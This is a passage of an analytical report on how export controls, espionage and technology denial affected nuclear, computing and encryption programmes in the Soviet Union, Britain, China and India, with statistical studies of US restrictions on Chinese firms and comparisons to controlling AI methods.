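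Kurchatov valued the intelligence, writing in a wartime letter that it let his team "bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the problem. But he could not tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from, so he suggested promising lines of research and they did the work again. Khariton, who led the design of the bomb, checked everything in case Fuchs was wrong or the Americans had planted the material. Gordin therefore doubts that the spying saved any time, though he accepts that it removed much uncertainty. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, also thinks the time saved is hard to quantify. He notes that most of the work of making a bomb is producing the fissile material, and that the Soviets had to figure out most of that themselves.

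Gordin's doubt seems too strong, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. Still, a quicker design need not mean an earlier bomb. Suppose, using invented numbers, that producing the plutonium takes 48 months, and that designing the bomb in parallel takes 30 months with stolen plans and 45 without. The test happens after 48 months either way. If the design would have taken 66 months without the plans, they bring the test forward by 18 months. How much time espionage saved the real programme depends on whether Soviet designers could have kept up with the reactor builders without the stolen plans, and on how far the stolen papers helped the reactor builders too.

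The first Soviet test astonished Washington. In 1945 many officials had thought that a country they saw as backward would need many years to build a bomb, although scientists who had met their Soviet colleagues before the war expected it sooner. As late as July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Undetected spying explains only part of that error. On Holloway's estimate, a Soviet programme without spies would still have produced a bomb between six months and two and a half years before the forecast date. The forecasters had also underestimated Soviet scientists and the country's ability to find uranium.

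The Soviet case supports both sides of the argument about secrecy. American secrecy failed because fewer than one in a thousand Manhattan Project employees were enough to give the design away. But if stolen information saved the Soviets one to three years, secrecy that held would have delayed them by that long, which is roughly what Groves wanted. As Wellerstein explains, generals like Groves wanted to make the bomb slower and more expensive for other countries to get, and did not expect to keep it from them forever.

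Neither figure measures the net delay caused by the secrecy the United States actually practised. Nobody has a good estimate of when the Soviets would have tested a bomb if the Americans had shared their methods freely. They would probably have tested one earlier, because the Americans could have helped with the reactors and separation plants, about which the spies had supplied less. Nothing in the record suggests that secrecy sped up the Soviet bomb.

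A delay of a year or two in getting the bomb could matter a great deal. In 1948, Stalin turned down North Korea's request to support an invasion of the South because he feared the Americans would intervene. He agreed in 1950, partly because he believed his own bomb would deter them, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*.

### Britain after the McMahon Act

Britain had helped start the American bomb project. It shared the MAUD report with American scientists in 1941, and about two dozen of its own scientists later worked at Los Alamos. British leaders expected the partnership to continue after the war, but Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, which barred sharing atomic weapons information with any foreign country. Most legislators did not know what Roosevelt had promised Churchill in secret wartime agreements.

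In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided, also in secret, to build a bomb alone. The scientists still knew what they had learned before the Act. William Penney, who had studied blast at Los Alamos, led the design work, and the team began from what he and others remembered of the American plutonium bomb. Fuchs, who was by then at Britain's atomic research centre at Harwell and had not yet been exposed as a spy, helped them.

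British scientists knew much less about making plutonium, because the Americans had kept them away from the production reactors at Hanford in Washington State. British engineers had some experience from a joint project in Canada, but they had to design the reactors and the chemical plant largely by themselves. The first reactor at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, started in October 1950, and plutonium metal followed in 1952. Britain tested its bomb off the Australian coast on 3 October 1952, five years and nine months after the decision to build one.

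British scientists had worked on the bomb's design before they lost access, but they had barely seen its production, which was what delayed them. This fits the idea that shutting people out from the start slows them more than cutting them off once they have learned the work. It does not prove it, because reactors take years to build even with full drawings, and Britain was short of money after the war and could not match American spending.

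Britain's independent work on nuclear weapons improved its bargaining position with the United States. The British tested a successful hydrogen bomb in November 1957, weeks after the Soviet Union alarmed the Americans by launching Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States restored full cooperation on weapons in July 1958. Britain would have had a weaker case for this if it had had nothing to offer. But the British soon put a version of an American warhead into service instead of their own designs, so working alone had not given them better weapons than they could have had by sharing.

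### China, 1955 to 1964

China's programme began with a great deal of foreign help. When Mao Zedong approved it in January 1955, China had few nuclear physicists. The most prominent, Qian Sanqiang, had spent more than a decade in France, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, use Chinese and Russian archives to trace the Soviet aid that followed. The Soviet Union signed six agreements covering everything from uranium mining to weapons. It also supplied a research reactor and a cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles, and trained Chinese physicists at an institute near Moscow. Beijing's Institute of Physics had about 60 nuclear physicists when the head of its Soviet team arrived in May 1957, and a total staff of 6,000 when he left two and a half years later.

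In an accord of October 1957, Moscow promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, and equipment for enriching uranium. Soviet weapons designers went to China in 1958 and lectured on how a bomb works. They had orders to describe only a 1951 design, and each could talk only about the part he had worked on.

Relations then soured, especially after China shelled an island held by Taiwan in 1958 without consulting the Soviet Union. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote that it would not send the model bomb for now, citing its test-ban talks with the West. The letter added that China would need at least two more years to produce fissile material and had no use for the technical data until then. This argument was self-serving, but it may well have been right that China needed the material before the data.

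The loss of the experts did more damage. By 23 August 1960 all of them had left the nuclear industry, taking important blueprints with them. Of 30 industrial projects the Soviet Union had promised to help build, nine were complete and another nine had to close for lack of equipment and materials. Chinese engineers often had to start over because they had not yet mastered the key technology.

Chinese leaders responded by concentrating their effort. In July 1959 Zhou Enlai, the prime minister, announced a plan to build the bomb in eight years without help. The nuclear ministry cut back some of its work to focus on the most urgent problems, and from 1962 Zhou chaired a commission of seven vice-premiers and seven ministers to push the programme through. The bomb was code-named 596, after the year and month of the Soviet letter. China tested it on 16 October 1964, five years and four months after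 the refusal.

The Chinese case, often told as a story of denial that backfired, does show induced effort, but it is much weaker evidence that China got the bomb sooner. The Soviet letter implied that China might have fissile material by mid-1961 at the earliest. The enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which its Soviet installers had left in July 1960, delivered its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964. The difference of about two and a half years is a crude estimate of how long the withdrawal delayed China. It is probably too high, because the letter's "at least two years" could have meant three or four, and because a famine would have slowed the work anyway. Shen and Xia don't estimate the delay, but they similarly conclude that the withdrawal may have slowed China considerably while perhaps strengthening Mao's resolve. Mao had said in 1955 that China could succeed alone if it had to.

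They also conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the earlier Soviet aid. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* disagrees, rejecting Soviet claims to have saved China at least 15 years and arguing that the aid became a hindrance in the longer term. Fifteen years looks far too high, but the aid must have saved some time, because the programme started with very few trained people and gained a reactor, a half-built industry and thousands of staff in about five years. Since China built its bomb after a period of intensive teaching followed by a cutoff, its case cannot show how a country would do if it were denied help from the beginning. A Soviet diplomat in Beijing later called the refusal a blunder because it came too late to stop the programme and left Moscow with no leverage over it.

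### The hydrogen bomb, a smaller secret

The design of the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion, is a closer parallel to an algorithmic insight. Early in 1951, Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller at Los Alamos found a way to make such a bomb work. Radiation from the atomic bomb compresses a separate store of fusion fuel before the explosion blows everything apart. A physicist could explain the principle in a few sentences, and no spy is known to have passed it on.

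Fuchs had reported only an early American concept for the hydrogen bomb. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, draw on a formerly secret history by the physicist Hans Bethe to show that this concept was wrong on every important point. One Soviet group worked on it. Another, which included Andrei Sakharov, came up with a "layer cake" of fissile material and fusion fuel. A test in August 1953 produced 400 kilotons, but the design could not be scaled up indefinitely. Soviet physicists arrived at their own version of the Teller-Ulam idea in 1954 and tested it in November 1955, both about three years after the Americans.

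Sources disagree about how independently the Soviets worked. Hirsch and Mathews suggest that a skilled laboratory could have detected the compression from radioactive debris of the 1952 American test. They also report that the Americans gave British scientists debris from the 1955 Soviet test, and that the British learned the principle from it. Holloway, who later had access to Soviet documents, told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the Soviets did not work out the design from fallout. Just before the 1955 test, the Soviet project's leaders wrote that they did not know whether the Americans had the same idea, though they thought it likely from the size of the American explosions. They had at least learned from those explosions that something better than the layer cake was possible.

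A fair estimate is therefore that a first-rate group with the state's full support took three years to rediscover a compact idea. The group spent part of that time on other designs, so a more focused search might have been faster.

China was faster still, as the dates of the first successful tests show.

| Country | Atomic bomb | Hydrogen bomb | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 3 months |
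| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 2 months |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years 1 month |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months |
| China | October 1964 | December 1966 | 2 years 2 months |

*The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) reports that China developed the weapon without foreign help. Liu Jie, the minister in charge of the nuclear industry, had asked the leader of the Soviet experts about hydrogen bombs and got no satisfactory answer. He concluded that Moscow would never share the technology and that China should start work on it before finishing its atomic bomb. A separate group began theoretical research in December 1960, so the interval in the table leaves out almost four years of work.

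The search was often clumsy. One team spent about a year on the Soviet layer-cake model before deciding that it led nowhere. Researchers borrowed every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 from a Beijing library and found a single useful sentence, an unexplained mention of Teller's "brilliant idea". Zhou Guangzhao, a deputy director of the theoretical division, learned more from magazine photographs of nuclear missiles, which were long and cylindrical. A layer-cake bomb would be a large sphere, so he reasoned that the hydrogen bomb must work on a different principle.

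China's hydrogen bomb comes nearest of these programmes to supporting the strong form of the backfire argument. Liu started early because he expected no Soviet help, and the one design the Soviets had been willing to share was a dead end. If China had trusted the Soviets, it might have waited for their help and lost time. But that compares denial with limited and misleading help. If the Soviet Union had handed over its two-stage design in 1960, China would presumably have had little left to discover. Starting after other countries had shown that hydrogen bombs worked doesn't explain China's speed either, because France also knew this and took far longer.

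### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Atomic programmes depended on a scarce material that took years to produce. While the Soviets were mining uranium and building reactors, their designers had time to check stolen plans or work out missing details, so a withheld design might not have delayed the bomb at all. An AI laboratory that already has enough chips can try a new training method within weeks, so withholding the method may slow it down immediately. A laboratory that is short of chips is more like the Soviet programme. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that stolen ideas will matter less if progress comes mainly from building larger systems with known techniques.

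Governments owned the bomb programmes, so they could classify the research, choose who worked on it and imprison anyone who talked. Other countries saw a bomb only when someone tested one. An AI company's researchers can resign and join a competitor, and foreign engineers can use its models every day, whereas Zhou Guangzhao had to work from a pile of magazines. Even with the powers of a wartime state, Groves caught none of the spies at Los Alamos, so an AI company's secrets will probably not last longer than his did.

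The number of teams also affects how quickly a country rediscovers a method. Each of these countries had one programme and only a handful of groups working on any given problem. Suppose a laboratory would need 24 months on average to rediscover a method, with the same chance of success every month. If six such laboratories search independently, the first will succeed after four months on average. Real laboratories read the same papers and tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, and the first to succeed may keep the method to itself. But a country with many capable laboratories is much less likely to spend years stuck on one wrong idea, as the Soviet and Chinese hydrogen bomb teams both did for a time.

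## What did embargoes on computers and encryption do to foreign industries?

Computers and encryption products had commercial buyers, unlike atomic bombs, which only governments bought. An embargo could therefore leave those buyers to domestic firms, as Napoleon's blockade did for French cotton spinners. The Soviet Union, India, China and encryption companies outside the United States all had this opportunity, with very different results.

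### Soviet computing under CoCom

In the late 1940s, the United States and its allies began restricting sales of strategic goods to communist countries through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Soviet computer engineers still started close to the frontier. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, dates their first stored-program electronic computer to 1951, two years after the first British one and before any other country in continental Europe had one.

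By the mid-1960s the American lead in computers was overwhelming. IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400-series computers between 1960 and 1963. Soviet factories took about 15 years to build perhaps 3,000 of the M-20, an important military and industrial computer, and its transistorised successor combined. Goodman traces much of the gap to Soviet choices. Soviet leaders wanted computers mainly for scientific calculation and saw little need for the business machines that were driving American growth. Soviet travel restrictions also kept specialists away from foreign colleagues. Goodman thinks the military could have had powerful transistorised computers before 1964 if it had pressed for them.

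The best-known original design was the BESM-6, a scientific computer by Sergei Lebedev. Soviet factories built more than 150 between 1965 and 1977, and until 1973 its processor was at least ten times as powerful as that of any other Soviet computer in serial production. The BESM-6 was about as fast as the American CDC 3600, but the much more powerful CDC 6600 had come out in 1963–64. Slow memory and a shortage of reliable storage devices also limited it.

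Soviet planners wanted a family of compatible business computers, so that an organisation could move to a larger model without rewriting its programs. Factories probably made no more than 1,000 computers in the first Soviet family, the Ural-10 series, over at least seven years. IBM launched its System/360 family at about the same time and had built more than 35,000 by 1970. On 30 December 1967 the Soviet government resolved to rely more on foreign technology. It then chose the System/360 as the pattern for the Ryad series, which it would develop with its East European allies.

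Cappiello (2010) points out in *Minding the Gap* that the resolution came within months of an American decision to allow licences for simple computer production lines in Eastern Europe. IBM had already sold older models to four countries there. Foreign technology now seemed available, so Soviet leaders saw less reason to pay for research at home, and a number of designers left the field as their funding shrank. Mikhail Sulim, a deputy minister who had argued against copying the System/360, resigned in 1970. If Cappiello is right, easing the controls did more to end original Soviet design than the controls had. But the BESM-6 and the Ural-10 were already behind their American counterparts, so it is far from clear that the Soviets would have caught up by persisting with their own designs.

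Soviet engineers had little trouble getting IBM's know-how. Goodman saw no effective way to deny them its software or manuals, which thousands of customers around the world already had. The CIA judged in *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) that IBM's technical documents, some of them proprietary, had helped more than studying its hardware.

Making the Ryad computers was harder, and the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) estimated that the project was at least three years behind schedule. To build 3,000 of the simplest Ryads a year, the Soviet Union would have needed 50–60 million integrated circuits, but it had made only 30–40 million in 1972, and the best ones were also needed for military equipment. It also needed 10,000 magnetic disc units a year and made almost none. The embargo hurt production. Much Western and Japanese chipmaking equipment got through,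 but the Soviet Union had not managed to buy a complete chip plant, and the US government had refused export licenses for two plants, worth nearly $50 million, to make magnetic tape and disc packs.

In a 1980 report, the CIA estimated that the Soviet bloc was about seven years behind the West in general-purpose computers in the mid-1970s. It expected the gap to grow, so that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s.

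Nobody has measured how much of this lag the embargo caused. Copying IBM can't explain all of it, because Japanese companies also adopted IBM's architecture and did well. Contact with the West seems to have mattered. East Germany was under the same embargo as its allies but knew Western computing better, and its Ryad model ran an unmodified IBM operating system. Hungarian users tried and failed to run an IBM program on the ES-1020, an early Ryad built in the Soviet Union and Bulgaria.

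The CIA's 1973 report attributed the delays mainly to poor direction and coordination. *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a study of American export policy, similarly found that the Soviet Union was bad at absorbing foreign technology in the fields where it lagged, largely for the same political and economic reasons that it lagged. More imports might therefore have helped less than the shortages suggest. There is no sign that the embargo backfired. It looks like a secondary cause of the lag until the late 1960s and a more serious one afterwards, when Soviet factories needed chipmaking equipment.

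### India's PARAM

In the 1980s India asked to buy a Cray XMP-24, an American supercomputer with two processors. Washington feared that India might use it for weapons work, and in October 1987 India settled for a less powerful model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The Indian government told parliament that this smaller model, the XMP-14, met India's needs and had processors identical to the XMP-24's, according to *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987), a record from the Rajya Sabha, parliament's upper house. India's weather service used its Cray to track monsoons. Engineers working on combat aircraft and missiles also tried to use it but were turned away.

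At about the same time, the Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) to build a domestic supercomputer. Computerworld's *India agency offers build to order supercomputer* attributes the decision to the American restrictions. C-DAC introduced the PARAM 8000 in 1991 and rated it at a billion arithmetic operations a second. Its engineers linked many small, readily available processors and divided each calculation among them, rather than imitating Cray's expensive processors.

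The processors were transputers, chips that the British company Inmos had designed for this kind of parallel computing. According to Geospatial World, the American embargo did not cover them. India had designed its own system to replace a foreign supercomputer, but it still imported the most advanced parts.

Stuart Auerbach's 1993 report for the Washington Post, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021), describes India's PARAM supercomputer as a commercial threat to Cray. The Indian government had spent $10 million developing it, the price of one Cray. The latest PARAM cost $350,000. It was far less powerful than Cray's best machines, but 28 times as powerful as a second Cray that India had agreed to buy for a research institute in Bangalore. India had abandoned that purchase in December 1992 after a two-year dispute in Washington over safeguards.

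Such power ratings flatter a parallel computer, because some steps in a calculation have to wait for others. If a share p of the work can be divided among n processors, the greatest possible speedup over one processor is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

A calculation with 95% of its work divided among 256 processors, the most a PARAM used, runs less than 19 times as fast as it would on one. PARAM was still useful. India's space agency used an eight-node version to process a satellite radar image in 40 minutes, compared with eight hours on its older VAX system.

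PARAM had 14 buyers by March 1993, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany. At $350,000 each, that comes to $4.9 million, about half the price of one Cray. India Environment Portal's *Fray over Cray* later reported 30 sales by C-DAC and about a dozen Indian institutions that had assembled their own machines. A Cray representative told Auerbach that Washington had created a competitor. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons, thought India's need to build its own computer vindicated the policy. They could both be right, since the refusal delayed India and also lost Cray a customer.

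India's case is good evidence that an embargo can induce domestic effort, but weaker evidence that it can backfire. About four years after Washington ruled out selling it the Cray XMP-24, India had its own supercomputer, which it could use in weapons research without foreign permission. This made India more independent, but engineers in many countries were turning to cheap parallel machines at the time, and India might well have built some even if it had been sold a Cray. The refusal probably led it to start sooner and spend more.

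### China's supercomputers

In 2013 China's Tianhe-2 became the fastest computer on the TOP500, a ranking of the world's supercomputers. It ran on Intel processors, and its builders planned to add newer ones in 2015 to raise its theoretical peak to about 100 petaflops, or 100 million billion operations a second. The American government refused Intel a licence to supply them. In February 2015 the Commerce Department also added Tianhe-2's builder, a Chinese military university, to its Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to provide controlled goods and technology to the foreign organisations on this list. The department believed that China was using its Tianhe machines in nuclear weapons work.

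In June 2016 China took the top place again with the Sunway TaihuLight, which used 40,960 Chinese-designed processors. It scored 93 petaflops on the TOP500's test, almost three times Tianhe-2's score. The timing makes it unlikely that the refusal led to this machine, although many people took it as proof that the refusal had backfired. A new processor takes years to design and manufacture, and TaihuLight appeared little more than a year after the refusal became public. A different Chinese team from Tianhe-2's built it, and its family of processors went back to about 2006. An earlier Sunway supercomputer had used Chinese-designed chips in 2011, when American processors were still on sale.

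The upgrade of Tianhe-2 is a better measure of the refusal's effect. The university used its own accelerator chip in place of the Intel parts it had wanted, and the improved machine entered the ranking in June 2018, about two and a half years later than planned, with a peak of about 100 petaflops. Delays are common in projects of this size, so the refusal may not account for the whole delay.

TaihuLight was also weaker at moving data in and out of memory than its headline score suggested. On HPCG, a benchmark that depends more on this, it first scored about 0.37 petaflops, against 0.58 for the older Tianhe-2. Chinese engineers had built a remarkable processor, but they had not yet replaced Intel for every kind of scientific work.

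In April 2021 the Commerce Department added seven more Chinese supercomputing organisations to the Entity List, including the chip designers Phytium and Sunway Microelectronics. Phytium relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which had already stopped supplying Huawei and reportedly stopped taking new orders from Phytium too. Phytium's design skill could not make up for losing TSMC, because few factories in the world could produce such advanced chips. Later that year Chinese researchers described work on a new Sunway machine of roughly exascale speed (about 1,000 petaflops), but they must have designed it before the listing. By then China had stopped entering its fastest computers in the TOP500 ranking, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the loss of foreign factories slowed the next generation.

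### American controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. American export controls on encryption in the 1990s are the closest precedent for controlling an algorithm. Until late 1996 the government classed encryption software with keys longer than 40 bits as a munition, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, and companies needed permission to export it. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every 56-bit key takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long as trying every 40-bit key.

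The rules treated printed and electronic code differently. In 1994 officials decided that Philip Karn, an American network engineer, could freely export a textbook containing complete programs for several strong ciphers. He needed a special licence to send the same programs abroad on a diskette, although anyone with the book could type them in.

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes export controls on strong encryption as a way to delay its spread to other countries and to influence what American companies developed. Intelligence officials accepted that they would gradually lose some of their ability to read foreign communications. The council warned that the controls were damaging the American information technology industry. Tech Monitor reported that it wanted the government to relax them quickly.

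*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a George Washington University survey, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from the 656 products from 29 countries that an earlier survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used strong ciphers, and the foreign products were on average about as good as American ones.

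The survey also shows how the controls helped foreign competitors. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, offered banks stronger encryption than the export versions of American web browsers had. By 1998 it had half the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in no more than 10% of its revenue, so American companies lost sales of other banking software too.

But the growth in the foreign count is poor evidence that the controls had an effect. Hoffman and colleagues searched the web and asked for tips, so some of the 149 additional entries may have been older products that nobody had listed before. They expected that the American count, 963 in 1997, had also risen, but they did not update it. The internet was creating demand for encryption everywhere. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that lobbied against the controls, paid for part of the work.

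The growth was also spread across many countries. Britain had the most products, followed by Germany, Canada and Australia, all American allies. The survey therefore shows that controls can help competitors in third countries, but it doesn't show progress in any country the United States was worried about. In January 2000 the US government simplified the rules for exporting encryption, though it kept the power to review sales of strong products to foreign governments and military organisations.

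### Why the outcomes differed

Foreign encryption companies could use published methods, which was a large advantage. At least 123 of the products in the survey used Triple DES, which applies an American government cipher three times, and at least 36 used Blowfish, by the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier. The companies still had to write good software, but they did not have to design the ciphers themselves. A secret AI training method would take longer to replace, so the encryption figures probably overstate how quickly foreign developers could respond to AI controls.

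Foreign encryption developers did not need factories, but computer makers depended on them. India could buy its processors in Britain, but Phytium had no comparable alternative to TSMC, and Soviet engineers with IBM's manuals still had to make the circuits. Like encryption, AI methods can be developed without a factory, as long as a laboratory has enough chips to test them.

China could respond to the loss of Intel's processors within a few years partly because its engineers had been designing their own for about a decade. In the Soviet case, a large workforce could not make up for poor organisation. According to Soviet sources that the CIA cited in 1973, Ryad employed 300,000 people, while the entire American computer industry employed 172,000.

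The Soviet Union also had a large, protected home market, but its customers had little influence over what they got. Goodman describes factories whose main target was the number of processors they built, and repairs that could take a year instead of hours or days. An agricultural institute in Uzbekistan used its Ryad computer for three hours a day, against a norm of 15, because it kept overheating in a room without air conditioning. Brokat, by contrast, sold to banks that could choose another supplier if its software failed.

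## What do statistical studies find when firms and scientists are cut off?

No one can observe how Soviet computing would have developed without the embargo, but economists can compare large numbers of Chinese firms that lost American supplies with similar firms that did not. Most use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an outcome among unaffected firms from the change among affected firms over the same years. The difference is the effect of the restriction, provided that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

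Two large studies found opposite results. Chinese importers that lost access to certain American goods in 2007 applied for more patents, while firms that the United States put on its Entity List between 2013 and 2019 applied for fewer.

### The 2007 China Rule

In June 2007 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for certain exports to China if the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer would put them to military use. The goods, which all had civilian uses too, included jet engines, machine tools, computers, telecommunications equipment and lasers. Exporters who misjudged a customer faced heavy penalties, so many avoided any sale that looked doubtful.

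Liu and colleagues used the way officials drew up the list to choose which firms to compare. A draft in July 2006 covered 77 product codes. After public comments, officials dropped 18 of them and restricted the other 59. The affected firms had imported at least one of the 59 before 2007, while the comparison firms had imported at least one of the 18 and none of the 59. Both groups had therefore bought specialised foreign products that American officials had considered restricting. The data cover 10,382 firms between 2000 and 2013.

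Compared with the other group, the affected firms' imports of restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5% in value. Their imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. Their research spending rose by 49.1%, their patent applications by 41.3%, and the number of inventors they named by 30.4%. Applications related to the restricted products rose by 65.1%, but those on other subjects also rose, by 41.6%, so the firms were doing more than replacing what they had lost. Private firms accounted for most of the response, though the sample had too few state-owned firms to say much about them.

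Chinese suppliers of the restricted products showed the largest percentage increase. Their related patent applications rose by 361%, but from almost nothing, and the increase amounted to about one application a year for every 14 suppliers. Their research spending and total patenting did not change measurably. Liu and colleagues had to identify the suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, seven years after the rule, so some firms may have become suppliers because of it.

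The 49.1% rise in research spending is less solid than it looks. Before 2007, firms reported some research spending in only about a third of the observations. A logarithm can't handle the zeros, so the study uses a related function, the inverse hyperbolic sine:

asinh(y) = log(y + √(y² + 1))

This behaves like a logarithm for large values of y and is zero when y is zero. But the step from zero to a given sum is bigger when the sum is measured in yuan than in thousands of yuan, so the percentage depends partly on the unit. The share of firms doing any research does not depend on the unit, and it rose by 3.6 percentage points from a base of 32%.

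Officials also chose the 18 dropped products by considering how useful each was to the military, how much of it the United States exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere, so the selection was not random. The restricted list contained many computer and telecommunications products, while the dropped products included textile machinery and laboratory reagents. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, point out that China's computer and telecommunications firms outpaced other industries in invention patents between 2007 and 2011, and were more inclined to patent for strategic reasons. Some of the extra patents might therefore have appeared even without the rule.

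Liu and colleagues tried to account for these differences by pairing each affected firm with an unaffected one of similar size, productivity and research history. Patenting still rose in the paired sample, but the rise in research spending could no longer be distinguished from chance. When they used a smaller set of firms with complete records, the rise in total patenting could not be distinguished from chance instead. Only patent applications related to the restricted products rose clearly in every version of the analysis. This is fairly good evidence that firms worked harder on what they could no longer buy, but weaker evidence of a general surge in innovation.

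The firms' sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% relative to the comparison firms, so the extra innovation is not evidence that they ended up better off. Liu and colleagues leave open whether it lasted or raised productivity.

The study also provides little evidence about the effect of restricting know-how alone. The final rule listed 14 kinds of software and technology as well as physical goods, but the study identified affected firms from customs records, which show only the goods. Its estimates also include the effect of losing any training that came with those goods.

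### The Entity List

The 2007 rule restricted particular products, whereas the Entity List names organisations. When a supplier applies for a licence to sell to a listed Chinese firm, officials usually start from a presumption of refusal.

In *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank working paper, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to the patents of listed firms. They searched a worldwide patent database and found 182 affected Chinese firms, including affiliates of listed groups. Their main estimates cover firms that were added to the list between 2013 and 2019. They matched each one with an unlisted firm in the same sector with a similar patent history, then weighted the comparison firms to make the two groups more alike.

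After listing, firms applied for 9.9% fewer patents than the comparison firms. The fall was 14.0% when adjusted for quality. Cao and colleagues measured a patent's quality by how often later patents cited it within three years, compared with other patents from the same year, field and patent office. A second method, designed for restrictions that begin at different times for different firms, gave a larger fall in total applications, about 24%.

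Cao and colleagues attribute the average fall entirely to firms that had already worked with inventors in the United States. These firms' total patent applications fell by roughly 19%, calculated from the paper's coefficients. Listed firms without earlier American collaborators applied for about 56% more patents. Their high-technology applications rose even more, but their international applications did not rise.

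The effects also reached firms that were not on the list. Unlisted Chinese firms in the same technical fields applied for about 7% fewer patents. Patenting also fell in fields that build on the listed firms' technologies, but total patenting rose in fields whose inventions the listed firms used. That rise resembles the response of Chinese suppliers to the 2007 rule. In both cases, losing access to American technology seems to have encouraged invention among domestic firms that could provide a substitute.

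### Do lost partners explain the difference?

The two studies differ in almost every respect.

| | 2007 China Rule | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| What firms lost | Particular American products | Most controlled American goods and technology |
| Firms studied | 10,382 importers | 182 affected firms and matched comparisons |
| Years of data | 2000–2013 | 2006–2021 |
| Patents counted | Inventions and utility models filed in China | Inventions filed anywhere |
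| Change in applications | Up 41.3% | Down 9.9% |

One plausible explanation is that losing goods encourages innovation while losing partners harms it. The 2007 rule took away products, but the Entity List also disrupted research relationships, after which listed firms named fewer American inventors on their patents. The split within the Entity List study fits this explanation well, because firms with no American partners to lose responded much as the importers did in 2007.

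If this finding is right, it matters a great deal for controls on AI knowledge, because people pick up tacit knowledge by working with others who have experience. But the evidence for it has several weaknesses. One is that the equation separating listed firms with and without American partners does not allow for a separate trend among unlisted firms with such partners. If Chinese firms with American ties were all struggling as relations worsened, the estimate would wrongly attribute some of their decline to the list.

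The result for firms without partners is also fragile. In years when they applied for at least one patent, they did not apply for measurably more than before, so most of the 56% rise seems to come from firms applying in more years. These firms also named more American inventors after listing, which is hard to explain as a response to American restrictions. Part of the pattern may arise because a firm that starts with no American inventors can only stay at zero or go up.

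It is also unclear whether the partners were outsiders. The patent records show where an inventor lived, so an "American collaborator" could be an engineer at the Chinese company's own laboratory in California. A company that lost that laboratory would lose staff and equipment as well as know-how. In a revised version of their paper, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025) now say that the fall was "primarily" due to firms with earlier American collaborators.

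Differences in the severity of the controls could explain just as much. Importers affected by the 2007 rule lost only a few per cent of their sales. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) estimates that being placed on the Entity List reduced a firm's revenue by 58%, its workforce by 33% and its assets by 36%, compared with similar firms. A company that has lost half its revenue will struggle to pay for research, whether or not it had foreign partners.

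The estimate covers only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese names on the list, because the rest had too little financial data. Each of the 149 had reported results for at least three years after listing, so the sample leaves out firms that closed quickly. Albertson and colleagues found no significant effect on the solvency ratio, a measure of financial strength, but their sample is poorly suited to detecting bankruptcies. Hayakawa and Yang, who studied companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges, found a much smaller fall in assets, of about 6%, in the first year. The typical loss may therefore be well below what Albertson and colleagues found, though it was probably still larger than the loss in 2007.

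The types of firm in the two studies do not obviously explain the difference. Most importers in the 2007 study seldom patented, while the listed firms included some of China's largest patent holders, but the evidence suggests that experienced inventors depend less, not more, on American know-how. In the paired sample for 2007, 59% of firms applied for a patent in a typical year before the rule, compared with 12% in the main sample, and the paired firms' applications rose by about 48%. Among listed firms, total applications barely fell at those with the most valuable patent collections in their industries.

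Timing does not explain much either. Cao and colleagues found smaller losses in sectors closer to the technological frontier, and Chinese firms were closer to it in the 2010s than in 2007. That alone should have made the later restrictions less harmful. But the later period also brought tariffs, investigations of scientists and foreign bans on Chinese telecommunications equipment, which may have hurt listed firms more than firms with similar measured characteristics.

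Differences in how the studies count patents explain at most part of the gap. The 2007 study includes utility models, which protect smaller improvements and face less scrutiny than invention patents, but granted invention patents also rose after the rule. Listed firms had less reason to seek protection in foreign markets they were losing, and their international applications fell by about 16%. But total applications, most of which were Chinese, also fell.

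The loss of partners and the severity of listing are therefore the two most plausible explanations, and the data cannot separate them. That would require firms that kept their American supplies and customers but lost contact with American engineers, and no study of Chinese companies has found such a group.

### Did listed firms spend more on research?

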